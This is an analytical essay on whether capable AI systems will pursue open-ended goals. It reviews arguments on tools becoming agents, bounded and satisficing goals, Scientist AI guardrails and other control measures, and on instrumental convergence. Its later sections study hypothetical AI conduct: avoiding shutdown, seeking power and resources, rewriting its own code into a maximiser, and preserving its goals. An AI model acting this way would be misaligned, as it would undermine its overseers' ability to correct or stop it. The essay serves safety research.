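Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a tool AI might lead its owner to turn it into an agent, even if no one had planned to. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the owner's resources. A good plan makes the most of those resources, which include the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This plan becomes better as the AI gets smarter.

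The plan needn't be stated so openly. It might be a complicated set of steps that ends up having this effect, or it might have the owner consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A planning tool is also easy to turn into an agent. As AISafety.info points out, anyone with a good one can put it in a loop, telling it to keep thinking of actions that make some goal more likely and to carry them out.

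Armstrong's readers objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" wouldn't create an agent, since the agent would carry on after the tool was supposed to have stopped. Someone replied that the tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan may still be to build an agent. Stopping the calculation doesn't limit what happens when a person follows the plan. The reply is right, but the argument applies only to a tool that searches over plans as broad as "reprogram me". Google Maps compares roads, so it will never recommend turning itself into an agent, however well it compares them. Armstrong said it would take much longer to find out how far his toy example applied to real systems.

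Even without such a plan, owners may remove people from the process to save money. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a superintelligence doesn't have to be an agent, since in principle it could only answer questions or optimise only for immediate results. But they expect developers to move toward autonomy because human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use. They conclude that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. This is a judgment about economic pressure, which they don't try to measure. It covers only the systems with the greatest impact, so it could be true even if most AI systems remained tools.

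### Agents whose goals end

All of these arguments could be right even if every agent had a bounded task. Amdahl's law applies equally to an agent translating a book and an agent running a company. Branwen's proof even requires the agent to learn when to stop acting.

In a footnote, he explains that a neural network trained only to minimise errors will spend as long as possible on every problem, so developers penalise it for each extra round of computation. The network then learns to stop once it has a good answer. This is the same remedy as Drexler's penalty for using resources.

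Carlsmith says explicitly that his planners needn't be open-ended. His definition includes a system that plans only when given a task and has no goals between tasks. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games, meets his standard for planning even though each game it plays ends. He cites Drexler's doubts about the value of "unbounded" agents, but says such agents aren't the focus of his discussion of usefulness. His 80 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that people will want open-ended systems.

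In Armstrong's argument, the new agent takes over whatever goal the owner gave the tool. If the owner asked for a plan to make a million paperclips, the agent has a goal it can finish. A very capable agent might not treat the goal as finished after making a million paperclips, but that is a separate problem that would also arise if the owner had asked for an agent to begin with.

The AI companies' own statements are also mostly about autonomy, rather than open-ended goals. As *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes, OpenAI defines the artificial general intelligence it is trying to build as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Most economically valuable work consists of jobs that somebody can finish. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI risk, says that the companies are building agents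 because users want them and investors are excited about them. This is a reason to expect agents, but not necessarily open-ended ones. The page adds that training AI systems for harder tasks makes them more "driven", which would be a way for them to develop open-ended goals, but that is a claim about the effects of training and has little to do with what customers want.

Even the most autonomous systems may have bounded goals. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, describes a scale that ranges from tools that need a person's approval for every action to systems that run continuously and that people can only override. The scale measures how little people are involved, so a well-made thermostat would score highly even though its only goal is to maintain a set temperature.

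The word "open-ended" can also mislead readers about what developers want. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman looked forward to agents that could pursue "an ambiguous, open-ended, complex goal" across several domains and over a long period. His proposed test was to have an AI make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000, which is a goal an agent could complete. He seems to have used "open-ended" to mean that the instructions leave the agent to work out the method. Kolt uses the word similarly when he gives market research as an example.

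### Aims that never run out

A better argument for open-ended goals is that the owners of AI systems may have such goals themselves. A company that made a profit this year wants a larger one next year. A government can't finish making its country secure, because its rivals are trying to do the same and each side's progress leaves the other less safe. Scientists who answer one question usually find several more. It seems natural for owners with goals like these to give them to their agents.

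Owners could instead pursue an endless aim through a series of bounded tasks, as Drexler expected. But they would have to choose each task, and Amdahl's law applies to choosing too. Suppose a manager spends an hour deciding on a task, and an agent then works on it for nine hours. If the agent becomes 90 times faster, it finishes in six minutes, and the manager's hour takes up more than 90 percent of the cycle. To get rid of that hour, the manager has to give the agent a goal from which it can derive its own tasks, such as "keep our product's revenue growing" rather than "fix this bug".

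This pressure favors larger tasks, but a large task can still be bounded. An instruction to raise sales by 5 percent before December could keep an agent busy for months without further guidance. If the company took an hour each quarter to review the results and set a new target, the agent would be idle for about one two-thousandth of the time. Few competitors could win by saving that hour, and the review also lets the company check whether the agent's work was useful.

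The target itself may cost the company more. If the agent could have raised sales by 8 percent, a company that asked for 5 has lost the other 3 percentage points. The manager can't be sure of setting the right target, because nobody knows in advance what an agent better than any human could achieve. Telling the agent to raise sales as much as possible avoids this problem. This seems to be the strongest commercial reason to give an agent an open-ended goal, and it applies even when nobody is in a hurry. The drawback is that the agent then has a reason to use every method that increases sales, including some that would damage the company in ways the sales figures don't show.

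Companies already design software to increase quantities that have no maximum. Branwen reports that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar material. Branwen makes a similar point about Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as an example of a tool. Google presumably keeps testing changes to Maps on users and retaining those that increase use, so Branwen concluded that Maps might really be a "secret agent" serving Google's interest in traffic and advertising revenue.

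It may be more accurate to say that the open-ended goal belongs to Google, and that the company and its software pursue it together. The program that calculates a route still stops when it has found one. But where the goal lies may matter little to someone affected by the result. Carlsmith describes how a company could automate its chief executive's planning with separate systems. One would generate plans, another would predict their effect on long-term earnings, a third would judge whether they were legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide them into tasks for other systems. Together they would try to maximise earnings, even though none of them would do so individually. A company could therefore buy only bounded services and still assemble an open-ended agent, if it connected them in a loop and stopped checking their output.

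Rivalry could make owners less willing to accept limits. Genewein and colleagues cite a theory about international competition. It holds that states tend to survive and expand if they adopt technologies that make them richer or more powerful, and tend to lose influence if they resist, whatever the technologies do for human welfare. Under this theory, open-ended agents would spread if they gave a state even a modest advantage. But they might not give one. An army whose agents pursued victory without limits might start wars that its government didn't want, which would make the state less likely to survive and expand.

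Developers may also build open-ended agents to find out how capable their systems are. Genewein and colleagues argue that nobody would recognise a superintelligence from its performance on mundane tasks, and that people would have to give it sufficiently abstract and open-ended goals. Ordinary tests have a maximum score, which improving systems soon reach. General scientific progress has no maximum, so it could serve as a measure instead, although the results would arrive slowly and be hard to interpret. A laboratory could limit such a test to a fixed time and a fixed number of computers, but it would still be deliberately giving the system a goal that the system could never complete.

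Finally, some people will want an open-ended agent for reasons other than profit or security. AISafety.info suggests that they may want to create a new species, or may do it "for the heck of it". AutoGPT, a freely available program from 2023 that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent, is a partial precedent. According to Kolt, users could tell it to conduct market research or build websites, and it could create further agents to help. It wasn't very reliable, and it needed the user's consent for certain actions, but its developers intended to relax that requirement over time.

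Given this kind of curiosity, somebody will very likely give a capable agent an open-ended goal eventually. It is much less clear how many people will do so with a superintelligence. AutoGPT's users depended on a model that a company had trained and could withdraw, and so would a future hobbyist, unless somebody released a superintelligence for anyone to run.

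## Positions in between: weakly goal-directed agents and AI kept free of goals

Some writers accept that companies will build large numbers of agents but doubt that many will relentlessly maximise a goal. Others think developers still have a choice, because they could build very capable AI that has no goals, or AI that is powerful in one field and harmless outside it.

### Agents that fall short of maximising

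Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people use "goal-directed" for very different things. Customers looking for an agent want something that gets a job done. Writers on AI risk mostly worry about utility maximisers, systems that always take whichever action scores highest on a single measure of how good the outcome is. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. But a machine can make an outcome much more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

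Grace imagines a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. The far end is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, buying research and founding a mining empire. Nothing physical could reach that end, because the calculations would take too long. She calls everything short of it a pseudo-agent, including people. A weak pseudo-agent doesn't look for strange new ways to reach its goal or modify itself to pursue the goal more consistently. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". None of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

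Owners want goal-directed systems because otherwise someone has to work out the strategy. Grace argues that this gives them a reason to buy some goal-directedness, but not as much as possible. It is hard to describe exactly what one wants, and a stronger maximiser does more damage when the description is wrong. Suppose a modest sales agent earns a company $10 million a year. A more relentless one earns $12 million but has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. If the company must pay for all the damage, the expected cost is $5 million a year, which exceeds the extra $2 million in earnings, so it should keep the modest agent. If it pays only a fifth, the expected cost falls to $1 million and it should buy the relentless agent. Grace accepts this problem and expects companies to choose more goal-directedness than is good for everyone else, though still not a very high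 degree.

She also mentions that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways. An AI system could similarly act like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable with forecasts and strategic plans, but never considers manipulating everybody's brains. Its goals might also not extend far into the future. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to pay for an AI that does.

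Some theorists expect weak pseudo-agents to turn into maximisers, since a system with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards and so has a reason to correct those preferences. Grace doubts that the corrections would reliably make them consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. The example shows that self-correction needn't end in maximising, but Grace doesn't know how common such failed repairs would be.

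Her critics reply that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design of the system. Familiar habits may be enough to drive a car across town. But if people ask for something humanity has never managed, such as preventing every disease, any system that succeeds must find a method nobody has thought of. Many of the available methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes ordinary tasks harder. An AI that places political advertisements well may win one election, but in the next it has to beat an opponent with a similar AI.

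This is a good reply to the example of the house-tidying machine, which would be useless for preventing disease, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect maximisers. A program can discover a new proof of a theorem, for instance, without acquiring anything. The danger depends on whether the new method requires action in the wider world, as it often would in medicine or politics.

It may also be impossible to say exactly where a system falls on Grace's spectrum. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour or its internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, it would be more useful to test for specific behaviour, such as whether an agent uses a forbidden method when the permitted ones fail.

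### An engine that many agents can use

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but thinks most of their intelligence will come from something that isn't an agent. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a large language model to a forklift. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no goals of its own. Developers train a language model mainly to continue text, and a person or an AI agent can then use the resulting ability for their own purposes.

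On this view, the agent is a thin layer added to a pretrained model by further training or by instructions. Barak estimated that more than 99.9 percent of the computation went into pretraining, the first stage. If many agents can use the same pretrained model, none of them is much more intelligent than the others, and a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one with a single dominant agent. Barak says such a world might not be safer.

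His figure described the models of 2023. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Cursor, which makes coding software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computation on the model after pretraining than during it. Composer 1.5 is only one specialised model, but it shows that the second stage need not be small.

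However, computation is a poor measure of how much a model learns from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), each token (a word or part of a word) late in pretraining gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, before it learns whether it succeeded, which is at most 1 bit. The essay suggests that this is why pretraining gives models broad abilities, while reinforcement learning makes them very good at the particular tasks developers choose.

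This supports Barak's account of where general ability comes from, but we can infer little from it about goals. A model that already understands business needs very little extra information to start pursuing higher revenue, just as a forklift driver needs only an address. So even a tiny layer directing the model could make the whole system pursue open-ended goals.

### Keeping control because it pays

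Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to remain in charge of AI, mostly for commercial reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using, and that companies won't let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo became the leading company with a strong safety record, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents.

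Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without approving its every action. Companies can audit a system, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the access it needs and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. The two writers expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to looking after machines. Such supervision largely avoids Gwern Branwen's objection that human approval makes AI too slow to compete.

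Self-driving cars are a favourable example for the commercial argument, because a crash is easy to see and people know whom to blame. The argument is weaker when a failure is rare, shows up years later or mostly hurts someone other than the company, as with the relentless sales agent. An AI that works well for a year also gives its owner a reason to spend less on supervision, and the owner may not discover the mistake until something expensive happens. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect companies to control ordinary, frequent errors. Companies would probably control the rest only if laws or insurers made them pay for the harm.

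### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers should stop making general-purpose agents their main aim. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building "Scientist AI" instead, a system that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. Its world model would propose theories to explain the available data, and its inference system would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

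The system doesn't settle on one theory. It weights each theory's answer by how probable the theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. Under one theory, which has a 70 percent probability of being correct, the risk is 1 percent. Under a rival theory, which has a 30 percent probability, the risk is 40 percent. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 12.7 percent. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would have judged the process fairly safe.

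Scientist AI's design tries to keep goals out at several points. Developers train today's language models to imitate human writing, and then often to produce answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model could pick up the human wish for self-preservation by imitating people, or learn to deceive them for approval. Scientist AI would treat human writing as something to explain rather than imitate. For example, if a company's website claims that its drug is safe, the system should consider whether the company wrote this because it is true or because it wanted to sell the drug.

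A system rewarded for accurate predictions could also learn to make its predictions come true. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or can't affect anything. Influencing real voters would not make a forecast about that world more accurate.

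The design also excludes persistent recurrence, in which a system's earlier states or outputs are repeatedly fed back to it, because a system could use this loop to carry a plan from one question to the next. Like other tool AI, the system cannot act on its answers.

Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. This would be a major advantage over agents, which may find more ways to exploit flaws in a badly written goal as they become more capable. However, no real neural network reaches the ideal solution, and the argument doesn't establish what kind of errors would remain. Small random errors would do little harm, but a consistent bias in favour of certain outcomes could be hard to distinguish from a goal.

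A system without goals might still be good at choosing what to learn, an ability Branwen considered a major advantage of agents. Suppose a material's melting point is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A predictor that assigns equal probability to every temperature can calculate that a test at 500 degrees will provide 1 bit of information, and a test at 900 only about 0.47. It can recommend 500, and a technician can run the test. Bengio and colleagues propose using predictions to design experiments in this general way. The approach would work well when each experiment takes a week, but much less well for a robot hand that needs thousands of attempts an hour.

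Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop these ideas. The paper is a research plan, so its claims about safety and usefulness still need testing on a working system, ideally against an agent trained with the same computing power.

### Limiting what a system can affect

A less drastic proposal would let AI systems act, but only in one area. *Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, defines a Bounded AI as one that can have large effects within a chosen domain but not outside it, and that obeys constraints preventing serious damage inside the domain. Despite the name, this is closer to a self-contained system than to a bounded task. It also differs from a quantilizer, a design that limits how hard a system optimises.

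The builders of a Bounded AI would have to state how large its effects could be, and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. Mateusz describes a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a separate non-AI program would check each experiment for safety before it began.

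AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already fits the description. It is very useful to biologists and has no obvious way to cause a catastrophe by itself. Mateusz also found some encouragement in the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Nobody had designed that gap, and Mateusz wasn't sure how long such gaps would last, so they are weak evidence that developers could choose a superintelligence's weaknesses and keep them in place.

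In some domains, the useful and dangerous abilities may be the same. Mateusz also gives the example of a programming agent that writes excellent software but can't deliberately introduce security flaws, yet a programmer who can find and repair a subtle flaw usually knows how to create one. Builders must also understand a domain well enough to predict what could go wrong, so Mateusz excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, though some parts of it might qualify. Bounded AI looks most promising for jobs like AlphaFold's and least promising for the general office and programming work that a language model can already do.

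### Turning answers into actions

Like any tool AI, Scientist AI could become part of an agent if someone put it in a loop. An outer program could use it to estimate how likely revenue is to grow after each of 50 possible actions, carry out the most promising one and start again. Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would pursue higher revenue without end.

Asking about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence doesn't solve this, because the program can still query the predictor about what would happen if a person took each action. Excluding memory from the predictor doesn't either, since the outer program can keep the records. As Mateusz notes, adding such a program to a model can expand its abilities, so a safety assessment has to cover the whole system.

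Bengio and colleagues plan to connect Scientist AI to agents in a similar way, as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. At a limit of 5 percent, it would stop the chemical process in the earlier example. The same predictor could therefore restrain one agent and provide the intelligence for another, depending on how its user connected it.

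So the design could prevent goals that nobody intended, but it can't prevent a user from adding one. That would still be a considerable improvement if accidental goals are the main danger. The owner of an outer program can read it, change its goal or switch it off, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably with a goal a neural network has learned. A company that kept the predictor on its own computers could also refuse to answer a suspicious series of questions. It couldn't do so if it released the model for anyone to run.

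### If others build agents anyway

A commenter on the Bounded AI proposal thought that a world sensible enough to settle for limited systems wouldn't be rushing to build dangerous ones. The commenter also thought that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others would soon be able to build a powerful agent, and one of them would do it. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already available and widely used, and that it might be possible to influence this.

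That answer depends on how much better agents are than people with good tools. Grace lists three possible advantages of agents. There may be no tool with the same ability, an agent can consider the final goal at every step, and it can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate device. She illustrates the last with mental arithmetic, where being skilled may save someone money on groceries but is little advantage when buying a house, because anyone will use a calculator for that. She suggests that people with tools might do most large, slow tasks, such as advanced science, while agents would be better at anything that requires rapid reactions. Buyers might also avoid agents whose values they can't check, even if the agents were somewhat more capable.

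If Grace is right, a good Scientist AI could take much of the market for research and planning, and fewer companies would have a reason to build open-ended agents for that work. The incentive to build them would remain in trading and warfare, where delays are harmful. Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may still release self-preserving AI because they misjudge the danger, think the profit is worth the risk, or want superintelligent machines to replace humanity.

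Their fallback is to allow agents and have a non-agentic system, the guardrail, supervise them. But a guardrail can stop only the agents whose operators install it. A government relying on guardrails would have to make them compulsory and would need a way to find out who was running a powerful agent without one.

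## Whether a bounded goal keeps a capable system bounded

Guardrails would matter less if a bounded goal were enough by itself to limit a system. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even an AI that has to make only a fixed number of paperclips might have a use for resources beyond its factory, because it could never be certain that it had finished.

### An AI that keeps counting

Bostrom imagines telling a superintelligent AI to make exactly one million paperclips. After making and counting them, the AI still assigns a small probability to having made the wrong number, because its memory of the count might be false or a camera might have failed. It could reduce that probability by counting again, building a better camera, or building a laboratory to design better cameras. If only the paperclips affect the AI's score, each of these actions has a higher expected score than stopping.

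Suppose an AI scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and is 99.9 percent sure that it has succeeded. Another count, with repairs if it finds a mistake, would raise its confidence to 99.99 percent and its expected score by 0.0009. The next two counts would add 0.00009 and 0.000009. The gains never reach zero, so if counting doesn't lower its score, the AI will count forever.

Drexler's penalty for using resources would change this. If each count subtracts 0.001 from the score, another count would lower the expected score, so the AI stops at 99.9 percent. If each subtracts 0.0001, it counts once more and then stops. The argument therefore depends on the system maximising its expected score with no penalty for extra effort. Few owners would want such a system, since they pay for the electricity whether or not the AI's score includes it.

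But a penalty of this kind limits the AI's use of resources, which isn't the same as limiting what it does. If the AI is 99.9 percent sure it has met its goal, removing the remaining doubt adds 0.001 to its score, so any action that did this with a smaller penalty would raise the score overall, however drastic it was. Locking everyone out of the factory, so that nobody could disturb the paperclips, might use almost no electricity. More capable systems also tend to find ways of doing things with fewer resources, so a penalty that stopped one model might not stop its successor.

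The AI could also write a small program that keeps counting after the AI has stopped. If developers penalize the AI only for its own work, it is penalized for writing the program but not for any of the later counts. They would also have to penalize it for everything the program does, and for any damage that doesn't show up as resource use. Even then, an AI that loses points for causing damage can never be sure that it has caused none, so it has a reason to keep looking for damage to repair. Developers can penalize that too, but someone has to foresee each such problem.

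Some tasks avoid Bostrom's problem. A translation program is scored only on the text it produces, so nothing it does afterward can improve its score. But an agent asked to make sure that every reader understood the translation could always question another reader to become more certain that it had succeeded. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking for a piece of work instead of a guaranteed result, although customers often want the result.

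### Stopping at good enough

Arbital's broomstick, which makes a cauldron overflow, has the same problem as the paperclip counter. Arbital's 95 percent rule turns the broomstick into a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

Arbital adds that every subprocess must be bounded too. Part of the broomstick's program might try to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, which would be an open-ended goal even though the broomstick's overall goal was bounded. A component that predicted spills could also use ever more computing power, because a prediction about the real world can nearly always be made a little more accurate.

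In Drexler's model, supporting jobs such as monitoring and supplying resources are bounded services too. Engineers can set such limits on parts they designed, but they are much less able to limit processes that a neural network developed during training, because they may not know those processes exist.

The 95 percent rule also applies only to the cauldron at one o'clock. In the cartoon, Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, which repairs itself and builds helpers that go on pouring. A plan that used such helpers could satisfy the rule, and nothing the helpers did after one o'clock would affect its score.

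Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer that scores one point per paperclip and needs an expected score of 9. It meets that target once it assigns a 90 percent probability to having built ten paperclips (0.9 × 10 = 9), so it does not need to build an eleventh or recount the ten.

Armstrong worries about a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. Suppose it could reach its target through a fifty-step plan. It could instead change one line of its code so that it always chose the plan with the highest expected score from then on. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so the rewritten system should also reach the target. The change therefore counts as an acceptable plan, and it may be much easier to find and carry out than the fifty steps. Building a separate maximiser would work equally well, and the new machine might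 carry on after the original had stopped.

This is weaker than the title of Armstrong's post suggests. The satisficer has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser to carrying out the fifty steps, since both are good enough. Its choice depends on the order in which it happens to consider its plans. That is still a serious fault, because its designers have specified which plans are acceptable but not how to choose among them. Armstrong returned to the problem in several 2015 posts listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page, including one on satisficers' undefined behaviour and another on how to define a limited satisficer.

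### The same means for many ends

Better cameras would help the paperclip counter, and they might also help a system designed to cure diseases or win elections. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to survive, acquire resources and improve themselves. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some achievements would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

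The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the instrumental convergence argument confuses the claim that something is useful to an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it whatever the consequences. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world, it takes a further argument to show that an agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

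Drexler questions what the thesis assumes about goals. He notes that Bostrom spoke of a wide range of goals, not all goals, and that the discussion assumes an agent whose goals concern the future. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Drexler argues that if superintelligence can serve any goal, it can serve goals of limited scope and duration, for which long-term power would be useless.

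In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It could improve its own mind or invent new technology first, but that would delay the delivery. The example depends on the phrase "as soon as possible". If the agent had a year to deliver the milk and lost nothing by preparing, it might have time to prepare a great deal.

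Drexler acknowledges that an economy of AI services would show some of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, although missiles don't. Companies improve their technology to compete, and AI systems acquire resources by providing something people will pay for, or by theft and fraud. He compares these tendencies to those of an ecosystem, which can develop in a particular direction without anyone planning it. The comparison answers the claim that a single agent must be behind the growth, but unplanned growth could still harm people.

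### How long the system looks ahead

Drexler's reply depends on how much a system gains from waiting. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or spend one step gathering resources and then take a reward of 3. Designers often give an agent a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Gathering is then worth 3γ, so the agent prefers it only if γ is greater than 1/3. With a γ of 0.2, the agent values the later reward at 0.6 and takes the 1 now, but with a γ of 0.9, it values the later reward at 2.7 and gathers resources first.

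If each further step of gathering tripled the reward, the agent with a γ of 0.9 would prefer to wait for 9, then for 27, and would keep gathering for as long as the tripling lasted. An open-ended goal makes this possible because there is always a larger reward to collect.

A capped reward removes most of the incentive to gather resources. If finishing the job is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that value by γ, an agent that is sure to succeed now can only lose by waiting. But if it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding now and a 90 percent chance after spending one step gathering resources, waiting is better when 0.9γ > 0.6, which means γ > 2/3. So a patient agent with a bounded goal may still gather resources if the job is hard, but it has no reason to continue once success is nearly certain.

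A deadline can have the same effect as a low discount factor. If scoring ends before the agent can use what it has gathered, gathering is worthless to it however large γ is. This works only if the system attaches no value to anything after the deadline. A developer can easily write a deadline into the training objective, but that doesn't guarantee the trained model will learn it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

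Alexander Turner and several colleagues tried to replace informal examples with mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in a simple world with a finite number of states. The agent receives a reward for each state it visits, and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest possible total of discounted rewards. They measure the agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

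Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, V* is the highest total reward it can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the paper's main example, the agent chooses between shutting down forever, entering a room on the left and entering a room on the right. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown leaves only one state, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. The right-hand room has a position from which the agent can stay put or move to another state and stay there. It can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. The left-hand room also has two connected states, but the agent can't stay put in one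 of them. If that state has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. For a very patient agent, the power of the corresponding position on the left is about 0.58.

The theorems generalise this picture. Suppose everything the agent could do in one state has a counterpart in a second state, which also offers further possibilities. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many give the agent more power in the second state as in the first. Another theorem shows that, if the agent can reach two separate regions only by two particular actions, moving to the region with more possibilities is optimal under at least as many arrangements as moving to the other. Since shutdown usually leaves one state and no further choices, most arrangements favour avoiding it.

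The results hold at every discount rate, although sometimes they are only ties. At γ = 0, for example, the agent cares only about its next reward, so if the rewards are random and have the same distribution, the left-hand and right-hand rooms are equally likely to be better. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this.

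The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally, and a trained AI may not. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), sets out to extend the theory to learned policies. For bounded tasks, the assumption that every arrangement of the rewards counts equally is harder to justify. A developer who wants a system to finish and switch off will try to make "finished and off" the best state. Such arrangements are rare among all the possible ones, but developers don't choose rewards at random, just as programmers don't choose characters at random when they write a program.

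Thorstad illustrates this objection with an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we swap these values among the states, most of the resulting agents will avoid shutdown. But the original agent acts on its own values, and we would need to know something about its training to say that it could easily have had the swapped values. Similarly, adding to the list of crimes a person could commit doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

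Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. Either developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad thinks the second is more plausible. If he is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

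That criticism seems right for any forecast that relies on counting states. But to find out whether trained systems will accept shutdown, we still have to study how training shapes their goals.

### If we know nothing about the goal

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and finds that in a single decision between two options, they are equally likely to favour either. For example, an agent calculating the digits of pi might be able to take a break to turn humanity's atoms into computers, but it might also dislike interrupting its calculations. Gallow argues that we can't rule this out if we know nothing about its desires. The even odds apply only to one-off decisions, whereas Turner's theorems concern actions that open up or close off later choices.

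With more than two options, some biases appear. If the agent's desires follow a bell curve, it is somewhat more likely to choose an option whose results are more certain. In Gallow's example with three options, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also finds biases toward keeping one's present desires and toward actions that allow more choices later. He finds none toward survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence as such. Gallow thinks becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, since the agent can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

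The bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to something it wants. This may be correct as an account of rationality, but an agent that predicts the consequences of changing its goal could still prefer to prevent the change.

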